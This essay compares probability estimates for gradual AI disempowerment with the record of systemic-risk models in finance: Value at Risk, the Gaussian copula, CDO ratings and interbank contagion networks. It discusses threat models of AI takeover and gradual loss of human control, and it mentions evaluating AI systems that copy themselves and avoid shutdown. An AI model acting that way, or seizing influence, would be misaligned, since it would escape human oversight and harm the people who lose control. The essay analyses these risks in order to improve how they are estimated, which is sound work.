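# Lessons from quantifying systemic risk in finance, climate and ecology for AI disempowerment estimates

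## Gradual disempowerment and the probabilities people have given it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated plan by AIs. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors described the idea in a 2025 paper. Most older accounts of AI catastrophe describe a system that seizes power quickly, often after deceiving its makers, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. People would lose influence over institutions because firms, governments and media companies would each find they do better with fewer people involved.

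Some researchers think this outcome is more likely than not, and have estimated its probability. A 50% risk would justify much stronger precautions than a 1% risk, so it matters how they arrived at their estimates.

Economists, climate scientists and ecologists have worked for decades on a similar problem, known in finance as systemic risk. This is the risk that a whole system fails because of how its parts interact, even if each part looks sound alone. A bank with good loans on its books can still fail because another bank that owes it money failed first. In a cascade like this, the failure of one part makes others more likely to fail. How far a cascade spreads depends on coupling, or how strongly the state of one part affects another. Two banks that have lent each other half their capital, for example, are tightly coupled. Gradual disempowerment, if it happened, would be a systemic failure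 in this sense. The record of these older fields, including their mistakes, is probably the closest thing to experience available to anyone estimating its probability.

### The argument

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a nonprofit that gives career advice, breaks the argument of Kulveit and his co-authors into six claims. In plain words:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests roughly, though far from perfectly.
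2. Several things keep them doing so: people vote, people choose what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may win important roles from people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this would widen the gap.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Powerful companies have often bent governments to their purposes, and an economy that no longer served people could do the same.
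6. Humanity could therefore lose its influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the third claim. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, defended this claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his reading of history, Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people with secure property made a country rich and strong. Once machines do the producing and the fighting, that reason disappears. A government might still treat its people well, but treating them badly would no longer make it less powerful.

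Competition explains why nobody opts out. In Duvenaud's example, once machines operate more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate looks reckless, even if everyone is fond of human surgeons. The fifth claim, about coupling, is that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy lets them replace more workers. Critics have attacked this mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, examines what the gradual scenarios leave out.

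Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous and may even grow richer, but their influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs. Duvenaud describes how the first might turn into the second. For a long time, goods and services get cheaper and people live in comfort while a machine economy grows. After that economy has doubled enough times, some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce, and people have to compete for it with machines that can use it more profitably. He compares people in this position to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth.

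The comparison with the aristocrats supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Duvenaud says they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting some small rent forever. Anyone who counts relative disempowerment as the bad outcome should therefore give a higher probability than someone who counts only destitution, and a still higher one than someone who counts only extinction. The published figures differ in which of these outcomes they cover.

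### What the published figures include

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave the most explicit number in 2024. Critch put "around a 35% chance" on humanity losing control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Critch gave "an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth" after AGI arrives and go extinct through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a mix of these. Critch places most of the 35% before 2030, and expects the gradual process to become irreversible mostly between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

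The two figures add up to 85% because Critch defines them so that they cannot overlap. If an early loss of control leads to extinction through automated industry, it counts towards the 35%. That leaves a 65% chance of getting past the early danger, which includes the 50% chance of gradual extinction. For a world that has survived the first AGI systems, the implied chance of gradual extinction is therefore about 77% (50/65).

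The 50% covers only extinction, so it is still not a probability of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and his co-authors describe it. It excludes futures in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. The cause also differs slightly. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly accept the replacement of humanity, an attitude Critch calls successionism, and to gain power by going along with it. In the 2025 paper, disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it. Critch's evidence for successionism among AI developers comes from personal conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

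Duvenaud's estimate is higher and less precise. In an interview recorded on August 21, 2025, Rob Wiblin asked him to divide his probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud defined "doom" as a world in 2100 where "almost everything that I value has been destroyed", which need not mean that everyone is dead, and put its probability at "something like 70% to 80%", without dividing it. Earlier in the interview, he had said the most likely future was a mixture, in which some gradual loss of influence is followed by a coup or another faster seizure of power that the loss made easier. Anyone who cites 70–80% as the probability of gradual disempowerment is therefore including sudden takeovers.

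Wiblin then asked Duvenaud how his estimate would change if a busy future full of intelligent beings, none of them human, counted as a good one. Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, and his remaining worry was that a stable ruler would fix the wrong values in place. The estimate therefore changes by a factor of about ten depending on what one values, even if one expects the same events. The rest depends largely on a prediction that competition will defeat every attempt at central control, and Duvenaud said he had "very weak intuitions" on that question.

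Others who take the argument seriously give no figure. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats keeping human control over more capable AI as a second problem that remains after alignment succeeds. It expects the chances to be especially poor if people lose control unintentionally. The 80,000 Hours profile describes its authors as "very uncertain" about how likely the scenarios are. It adds that some versions might look like a utopia, with benevolent AI running a society of happy people.

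The better-known estimates of AI catastrophe, half-jokingly called p(doom), are of little help here because they combine different routes to catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists values from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to 10–20%, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It also lists 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's fuller wording, which combines the risks of something going wrong with the model and with "people, organizations, nation states". Sizzltek wiki's *P(doom)* describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers that also combined outcomes, covering "human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment" within a hundred years. The mean answer was about 14%, but nobody can tell how much of that is for disempowerment,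 let alone gradual disempowerment.

Newer expert forecasts define outcomes more precisely, but mostly in terms of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which an event counts as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Humanity could lose all its influence without a catastrophe in this sense. A separate question was closer to the political part of the argument. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. This is at best a related risk, because people still govern in an autocracy.

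A few exercises have addressed the gradual route more directly. In an online survey in August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers had to assume that an AI-caused existential catastrophe had happened and divide the probability among scenarios. In one scenario, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The median share for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Because the survey took the catastrophe as given, these shares don't measure how likely it is.

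For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 forecasters and AI specialists in 2023 to predict the year in which AI would displace people as the main influence on the course of events. The group that worried about AI gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptical group 2450. This may be the closest question to gradual disempowerment because it is about influence, but it covers both sudden and gradual displacement and leaves open whether displacement is bad. In a wider survey, Imagining the Digital Future (2026) found that 56% of experts expect advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That result is hard to use because the three verbs cover everything from suggesting a route to ruling as a dictator.

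Forecasting platforms need questions that a judge can settle, and the Forecasting Research Institute developed one about "administrative disempowerment" before 2030. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gives the full criteria. Any one of five events is enough, for instance AI systems locking at least 1% of a country's people out of their money for a year, or keeping at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A thin market on Manifold put the probability at 34%, while 16 forecasters on Metaculus put it at 7.9% for a question with the same title. An overly strict fraud detector in one small country could be enough for a yes, yet the answer would be no in a world where people had lost all influence but could still reach their bank accounts.

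### Why these numbers are judgements

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a figure of this kind, presumably including himself, "is really just making a wild guess". That may be too harsh, since experienced people can make informed guesses. But these guesses differ from the output of a model, more because of the nature of the problem than because of the people making them.

An insurer pricing a fire policy starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. There is no record of a civilization handing its economy to machines, so an estimator has to choose some other class of events to count, and that choice largely determines the answer. Estimates can differ widely as a result, as they did between two groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from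 the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics ended at a 0.12% probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group ended at 20%, more than 160 times as high. One informal exercise that tried several reference classes in turn produced probabilities from 5% to 60% for AI control over the resources humans now hold.

The estimates also use different end points. Critch counts extinction, Duvenaud counts the destruction of what he values, and the 2026 panel counted deaths. Duvenaud calls claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague. He says that testing one would require defining what it means for a group to want something, then working out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that finding measurements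 that track a loss of influence, and not just heavy use of AI, is a separate problem.

Then there is the matter of steps. For a sudden takeover one can at least write down a chain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does so with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives in a given period (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals differ from ours (p₃), and that people cannot correct it (p₄). Doom comes either from a misaligned AI or from an aligned one that nobody can correct, which gives

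P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

With made-up values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the result is about 21%. The inputs are still guesses, but a critic can point to the one that looks wrong. In the gradual route, no takeover happens on a particular day, so p₂ has no distinct event to describe. One could stretch "takeover" to include a slow transfer of influence, but then that one factor would cover nearly everything in dispute.

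Splitting the gradual route by system does not help much either, because the systems are coupled. Suppose that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of ceasing to serve people this century. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If instead losing the economy raises the chance of losing the state to 60%, and losing both raises the chance of losing culture to 80%, the answer is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 9.6%. That is twelve times as large, even though each system's overall chance of failing can still be 20%. Nobody has measured these couplings. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that they also run in both directions, with a captured state speeding up the automation that captured it. That leaves no natural order in which to multiply the probabilities, so a calculation would have to follow all three systems together through time.

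The same entanglement makes it doubtful that the gradual risk can be added to other AI risks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the gradual risk depend on misaligned AI or on a few people concentrating power, both of which already appear on most lists of AI dangers. Critch's method avoids counting the same death twice, but Critch still chose where to divide the 35% from the 50%. Critch also asks readers to treat the total as "a conditional forecast that I'd like you to change if you can". If they succeed, the forecast will be wrong partly because of how readers responded to it.

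Evidence will not settle the disagreement soon either. Participants in the 2023 study spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap between the two sides. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would catch AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The answer should close about 5% of the gap on average.

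### Five kinds of number

Researchers who study systemic failures have given at least five kinds of answer to the question "How big is the risk?" The table illustrates them with invented figures for a house with old water pipes.

| Kind of number | What it gives | The house |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of parts | An order of the parts by how much each would add to a failure, or suffer in one | A plumber names the kitchen main as the pipe to replace first |
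| Conditional loss | The harm to expect if a stated shock occurs | If the main bursts during a weekend away, repairs will cost $20,000 |
| Threshold | The level of pressure beyond which the system behaves differently | The pipes freeze and split once the loft is colder than −6 °C |
| Expected damage | The harm averaged over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability | With a 1% chance of a burst each year, the average cost is $200 a year |
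| Unconditional probability | The overall chance of an outcome by a given date, with no condition assumed | The chance of at least one burst over a 30-year mortgage is 26% |

Critch and Duvenaud give numbers of the fifth kind, which are the hardest to produce. The 26% in the table is 1 − 0.99³⁰, so calculating it requires a yearly base rate and the assumption that the rate holds for thirty years. A threshold yields a probability only when someone can also forecast whether conditions in the loft will cross it. Expected damage also requires probabilities, but they can't be recovered from the result, because a 1% chance of losing $20,000 and a 100% chance of losing $200 both give an expected loss of $200.

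Conditional probabilities are easier to defend because they leave out the hardest part, which is estimating how likely the condition is. The 2026 panel's figures are conditional, at 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, though they give the chance of a harm while the table gives its size. Converting them into an overall probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and rapid progress had a 40% chance, the overall probability would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. If rapid progress had an 80% chance, it would be 8.4%. A ranking doesn't require this estimate and is enough for some decisions, such as the plumber's decision to replace the kitchen main without knowing how likely it is to burst.

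## Value at Risk and the Gaussian copula before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks produced unconditional probabilities every working day. They had long price records, large staffs of mathematicians and money that depended on the answers. They used Value at Risk to estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, and the Gaussian copula to estimate how many loans in a pool would default together. Both methods failed badly in the crisis, for reasons that are directly relevant to the AI estimates.

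### Value at Risk

Value at Risk, or VaR, is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two to three days a year. VaR does not measure how large those losses are, so a bank that loses $11 million on its worst days can report the same VaR as one that loses $1 billion.

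The simplest way to estimate the 99% VaR is to list the portfolio's results over, say, the last 500 trading days and take roughly the fifth-worst loss. Another way is to measure the standard deviation of the daily results, which is the typical size of a daily swing, and assume the results follow a bell curve (also called the normal or Gaussian distribution). On a bell curve, 1% of days fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the 99% VaR is about 2.33 times the standard deviation.

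With either method, the result depends on the period the data come from. Take a $1 billion fund whose standard deviation over two calm years was 0.5% a day. Its VaR is 2.33 × 0.5% × $1 billion, or about $11.6 million. If markets then become four times as volatile, the fund will lose more than that on about 28% of days instead of 1%. A backtest, which checks a risk measure against past events using only data available before they happened, would not have revealed this problem if the period tested was also calm. A longer history would help, but new products may not have one. Securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, dated only from the 1990s.

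### The 25-sigma days

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event expected once in 100,000 years. But Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that under a bell curve a 25-sigma (25-standard deviation) move would happen on one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They compared the odds to winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

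The table compares some of their results with those for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation. This distribution has fatter tails, meaning that extreme days are more common.

| Size of daily loss | Bell curve: one day in | Fat-tailed curve: one day in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 44 days | 49 days |
| 5 sigma | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
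| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

The two curves are almost indistinguishable at two sigma, where there is plenty of data, but differ by more than 130 orders of magnitude at 25 sigma, where there is none. The difference comes from their functional form, the shape of equation chosen to link two quantities, which determines a model's results beyond its data. Dowd and colleagues dismissed fat tails as an excuse, arguing that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. It does make a difference with the curve in the table, because a single 25-sigma day becomes no more than very bad luck.

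Several such days in a row are much harder to excuse, because even under the fat-tailed curve, two in a row would occur only about once in 20 million years if the days were independent. Either the bank's estimate of the standard deviation was far too low for the current market, or the bad days had a common cause.

Executives had used the same excuse in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed and at least two of its partners called the losses a "10 sigma" event. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to such claims. Suppose someone thinks the bell curve is a million times more likely to be right than a rival curve on which a 10-sigma day comes once in a million days. After one such day, the odds are about 130 billion to one in favour of the rival. A reported 10-sigma event is therefore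 mostly evidence against the model used to calculate the sigma. In January 2015, well after the crisis, Viniar's successor still described a jump in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move", as Currie (2015) noted in *Fat-tailed statements*.

### How the Gaussian copula works

A lender's main worry is that many borrowers will default at once. This worry became urgent in the late 1990s as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) spread. To create a CDO, a bank pools bonds or loans and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The safety of the top tranche therefore depends largely on whether borrowers default separately or together.

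Insurers had faced a smaller version of this problem with annuities for married couples, which may go on paying until both spouses have died. They priced these annuities by multiplying the spouses' probabilities of survival as if they were independent, but bereavement raises the risk of death. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, describe how actuaries modelled this "broken heart" effect with a copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, and found that the effect reduced the value of such annuities by about 5%. David X. Li, a statistician who had taught alongside one of those actuaries, saw that the risk of companies defaulting could be modelled in the same way.

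Independence between borrowers was "obviously not realistic", wrote Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, because defaults rise in recessions and fall in booms. His method has four steps:

1. For each borrower, estimate the probability of default by every future date. Li took these from the market prices of the borrower's debt, which react faster than historical default rates.
2. Convert each probability into a cut-off on a bell curve. A 5% probability becomes −1.645, because 5% of the curve lies below that point.
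3. Link the bell curves with a correlation, ρ, between 0 (no connection) and 1 (the borrowers move as one). Two borrowers default together when both draw numbers below their cut-offs.
4. Have a computer draw many thousands of sets of linked numbers, convert them back into default dates and count the results.

For two borrowers with a 5% probability of default each, independence gives a joint probability of 0.25%. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 0.7%. The third step requires an assumption, because many different joint distributions fit the same individual probabilities. Li acknowledged that the problem "has no unique solution" and discussed several copulas. The Gaussian copula caught on because it was familiar, easy to program and already implicit in a widely used system from J.P. Morgan.

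Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician working for a credit-risk firm, had already solved a special case in 1987 that needs no simulation. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives the full derivation. It assumes a very large pool of similar loans, each with default probability p, and the same correlation ρ between any two borrowers. The fortunes of borrower i are

Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ.

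Y is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The borrower defaults if Xᵢ falls below the cut-off N⁻¹(p), where N(z) is the share of the bell curve below z and N⁻¹ is its inverse.

Once Y is known, only luck separates the borrowers, so their defaults are independent, with probability

p(Y) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ)].

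In a very large pool the luck averages out, and the share of loans that default is simply p(Y). The chance that more than a share x will default is therefore the chance that the economy is bad enough to push p(Y) above x:

P(more than x default) = 1 − N[(√(1 − ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ].

If each loan has a 5% probability of default, the chance that more than 20% of the pool defaults depends heavily on the correlation. N⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and N⁻¹(0.20) is −0.842. With a correlation of 0.1, the expression in brackets is (0.949 × −0.842 + 1.645) / 0.316, or 2.68, and the chance of a draw above 2.68 is about 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.3, it is (0.837 × −0.842 + 1.645) / 0.548, or 1.72, and the chance rises to about 4.3%. If the defaults were independent, the chance would be less than one in 10⁶⁰ for a pool of a thousand loans.

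The expected share of defaults is 5% whatever the correlation, but a higher correlation makes it more likely that either very few loans fail or a great many do. For an investor who holds the top 80% of the pool and recovers nothing on failed loans, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a loss more than ten times as likely. Vasicek illustrated how much this matters with a lender who wants a 99.9% chance of survival. The lender needs capital worth 11 standard deviations of the portfolio's losses, whereas 3.1 would be enough if losses followed a bell curve.

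### AAA ratings and what happened to them

Credit rating agencies used models of this family to rate CDOs built from mortgages. When banks bundled home loans into securities, the middle tranches, rated around BBB, were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, describes how banks pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage securities into CDOs, and the agencies rated most of the resulting debt AAA, their highest grade. The agencies believed that if one mortgage security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

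Vasicek's formula suggests why that was a mistake. In a large pool of mortgages, the luck of individual households averages out, leaving Y, the shared factor, which for mortgages is mostly house prices. Two BBB tranches from two such pools will then fail in much the same circumstances, even if the pools have no households in common. A correlation that is reasonable for single borrowers can therefore be far too low for tranches. Yet when Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO model in 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, the same figure it used for companies in one industry.

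Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Vasicek puts the default probability for an Aa rating, the second-highest grade, at only about 0.1%. A US Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that, from July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these products to junk. On a single day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs.

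Ospina and Uhlig (2018) complicate this story in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, which measured holders' actual losses. AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013, and Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of these securities "modest". Subprime AAA securities did best, losing 0.42% against 2.2% for prime ones, according to their figures as quoted in a blog post, *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Losses on all mortgage securities without government backing came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

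These findings conflict less with the Senate's than they seem to. A downgrade is a revised forecast, and a bond with a junk rating may still pay in full. Ospina and Uhlig also studied mortgage securities, while the worst losses were in the CDOs made from them. Citigroup lost $34 billion on those CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. The agencies' methods therefore worked tolerably well for pools of loans but failed for pools of tranches, where the risk depended almost entirely on the correlation.

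### Four explanations

In *Recipe for Disaster*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) blamed the Gaussian copula formula and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making them so much money. The mathematical complaint is fair. If the formula had been right, a single correlation would have explained the prices of all the tranches of a CDO, but traders always needed a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones. On many days during the crisis, no correlation could reproduce the market price of the safest tranches.

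But banks' largest losses do not fit this explanation well. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) point out in *'A device for being able to book P&L'* that the heaviest users of Li's method were traders in CDOs of corporate debt. Some of them lost a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses were on mortgage CDOs, which the rating agencies had rated with simpler models that predated Li's work.

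The agencies' inputs to those models are a more likely cause. The agencies had little data on how mortgage securities fail together, so they set the correlations largely by judgement. They estimated default probabilities from a period with one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. Underestimating default probabilities may have done as much damage as underestimating correlations. In the worked example, keeping the correlation at 0.1 but doubling the default probability from 5% to 10% raises the chance of more than 20% defaulting from 0.4% to 6.3%, a larger increase than tripling the correlation produced. Making both changes raises the chance to 14.6%, nearly forty times the original figure.

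Errors of this kind should make some ratings too harsh and others too lenient, but incentives ensured that the lenient ones dominated. Agencies earned fees from the banks whose products they rated, and a U.S. Senate investigation found that the top three doubled their revenues between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year. Banks could download Standard & Poor's model and test a CDO before submitting it. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. A high yield usually means that investors see a high risk, so such a program favours securities whose risk the model underrates.

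Not all of the copula's users trusted it. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight of the mathematicians known as quants before the crisis, and four of the five who gave an opinion of the model were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. They kept using it because everybody else did. One quant who had a low opinion of the copula called a model "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. A trader's bonus depended on booking the expected profit from a ten-year deal in the year it was made, and accountants would accept that only if the valuation came from the market's standard model.

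The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also put more blame on people than on mathematics. It concluded that the crisis did not come from "computer models gone haywire", though it added that "risk management became risk justification". The inputs and the incentives together probably explain the most. The formula was crude, but a careful user could have entered a correlation of 0.8 and a fall in house prices and seen that the top tranches looked dangerous, though hardly anyone had a reason to do so. The quants' testimony suggests that more warnings about the model's limits would have changed little, since its users already knew those limits.

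### Endogenous risk

When banks filled CDOs with assets whose risk the rating models underestimated, they made the models less accurate. The economists Jón Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk created by the reactions of people inside the system, including their reactions to risk measurements. Their best-known illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway on its opening day in 2000. The chance that a thousand pedestrians will fall into step by accident is practically zero. But when a bridge moves sideways, everyone on it adjusts their footing at the same time, which makes the bridge move more, so a small sway is likely to become a large one.

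VaR limits can have the same effect in a market. Suppose ten funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares and must each keep their VaR below $15 million. In calm conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.5% a day, each has a VaR of $11.6 million. Then bad news raises the standard deviation to 0.8%, and VaR rises to $18.6 million. To get back under the limit, each fund has to sell about $194 million of shares, or nearly $2 billion across all ten. The selling pushes prices down and the standard deviation up, say to 1.2%. Each fund is now over its limit again and has to sell another $269 million. Each manager has followed a sensible rule, but each fund's sales have increased the risk to the other nine.

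Something similar seems to have happened in the week of the 25-sigma moves. Khandani and Lo report that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, which trade by computer model, lost between 5% and 30% that month. Goldman's explanation, which appeared in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), was that funds were cutting their borrowing in a market with few buyers, and that there had been no real news about the companies whose shares they held. This would be the common cause needed to explain several terrible days in a row. A smaller case occurred in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. Traders said that one large hedge fund began to close its CDO positions, which moved prices against everyone else with the same positions, who then rushed to close theirs.

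Firms can also respond by loosening the rule. Goldman's mortgage department exceeded three new VaR limits in three weeks in early 2007, and its risk managers kept setting higher temporary ones. This avoids a forced sale, but the limit no longer constrains risk.

Neither VaR nor the one-factor copula can represent such feedback. In Vasicek's equation, borrowers default together only because they share an economy, Y, and their defaults do not make Y worse. The model also leaves out the losses that a failed bank passes on to its creditors. After the crisis, economists proposed measures such as CoVaR, which estimates how large the whole financial system's losses could be when one bank is in distress.

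### The same two errors in AI estimates

Anyone who estimates gradual disempowerment by multiplying separate probabilities for the economy, the state and culture is treating them as independent, as insurers did with the deaths of married couples. In the earlier example, each system had a 20% chance of failing, so independence put the chance of losing all three at 0.8%. Vasicek's equation gives a rough idea of how much this changes when a common factor, such as how completely AI can replace human work, affects all three. A correlation of 0.3 raises the chance to 2.9%, and 0.7 raises it to 8%. Analysts in finance chose correlations badly even though they had default records and market prices to estimate them from, which people estimating disempowerment lack.

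Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If losing any one of the three systems is enough for disempowerment, independence gives a 49% chance, and perfect correlation only 20%. Li likewise found that contracts that pay out on the first default in a group become less valuable as correlation rises. Whether the independence assumption makes the estimate too low or too high therefore depends on whether disempowerment requires all the systems to fail or just one. Even a well-chosen correlation would leave out feedback between the systems. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, the systems behave more like the ten funds than like the pool of loans.

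The long record of Western states treating their citizens well may be weak evidence that they will continue to. If Duvenaud is right that they did so because they needed people's work, the whole record comes from conditions that advanced AI would end, and two hundred years of it may be no more informative than a decade of mortgage data from a housing boom. This does not mean that failure is likely. A rating agency that threw out its boom-time data would still not have known the true default rate, but it could have looked for places and periods in which house prices had fallen. The nearest equivalent for AI might be states that already depend little on their citizens' work, such as those that live on oil revenue, although they differ from an automated economy in many other ways.

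## Models of bank failures spreading through a network

Economists use network models to describe how a bank can fail because another bank did not repay it, which Vasicek's equation cannot do. The main input is a table of who owes how much to whom. The models estimate which banks would fail after a given shock and how much their creditors would lose.

### Who can pay whom

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, supplied the rule on which most of these models rest. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has. If it cannot pay in full, its creditors share its assets in proportion to their claims and its shareholders get nothing. In symbols, the total that bank i pays is

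pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ).

Lᵢ is everything bank i owes, cᵢ is what it holds outside the network, such as mortgages, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts owed to bank i. Each bank's payment depends on what the others pay, so one has to solve for all the payments together.

For example, bank A owes bank B 100, and B owes bank C 100. A has assets of 60, and B has 20 besides what A owes it. A can pay B only 60, so B has only 80 to pay C, and C loses 20.

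Now suppose that each default destroys half of the failed bank's assets through legal fees, delays and hurried sales. A pays 30. B then has 50, loses half of that in its own bankruptcy and pays 25, so C loses 75. The extra 55 is the value the two bankruptcies destroyed, 30 at A and 25 at B. Without such costs, the network only determines who bears a loss that has already happened.

Half is a severe assumption. In *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2016), Glasserman and Young cite estimates that legal and administrative costs in the 25 largest bank failures in a US sample from 1986 to 2007 ranged from 0.3% to 13% of assets, with a median of 5.7%. At the median, C would lose about 28. But when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its creditors recovered only 28% of what it owed them, although part of that loss predated the bankruptcy. Most of C's possible loss therefore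 depends on a number that economists have little evidence about.

In a chain of debts, one can calculate what each bank pays by working from one end to the other, but real banks borrow in loops, so each bank's payment depends on the others'. Suppose X and Y each owe 100, half to the other and half to depositors, and each has 40 of outside assets. If both paid in full, each would have 40 + 50 = 90, which is 10 less than it owes. If each pays only 90, the other receives 45 instead of 50 and has 85. Repeating the calculation gives 82.5, then 81.25, and the payments converge to 80. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

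That second guarantee can fail once defaults are costly. If X and Y each have 60 of outside assets and both pay in full, each has 110 in total and can cover its debts of 100. But if a default destroys half of a bank's assets, there is another solution, in which each bank receives only 20 from the other, defaults with assets of 80 and pays out 40. The balance sheets are the same in both cases, so which outcome occurs depends on something outside the equations, such as whether creditors expect the banks to survive.

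### Little contagion on paper

In the years before the crisis, researchers, many of them at central banks, ran simulations of this kind on real banking systems. They usually made one bank fail, assumed that its creditors lost a fixed share of their loans to it, and checked whether any creditor lost more than its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Any bank that did also failed, and the researchers repeated the check until there were no new failures. Then they started again with a different bank.

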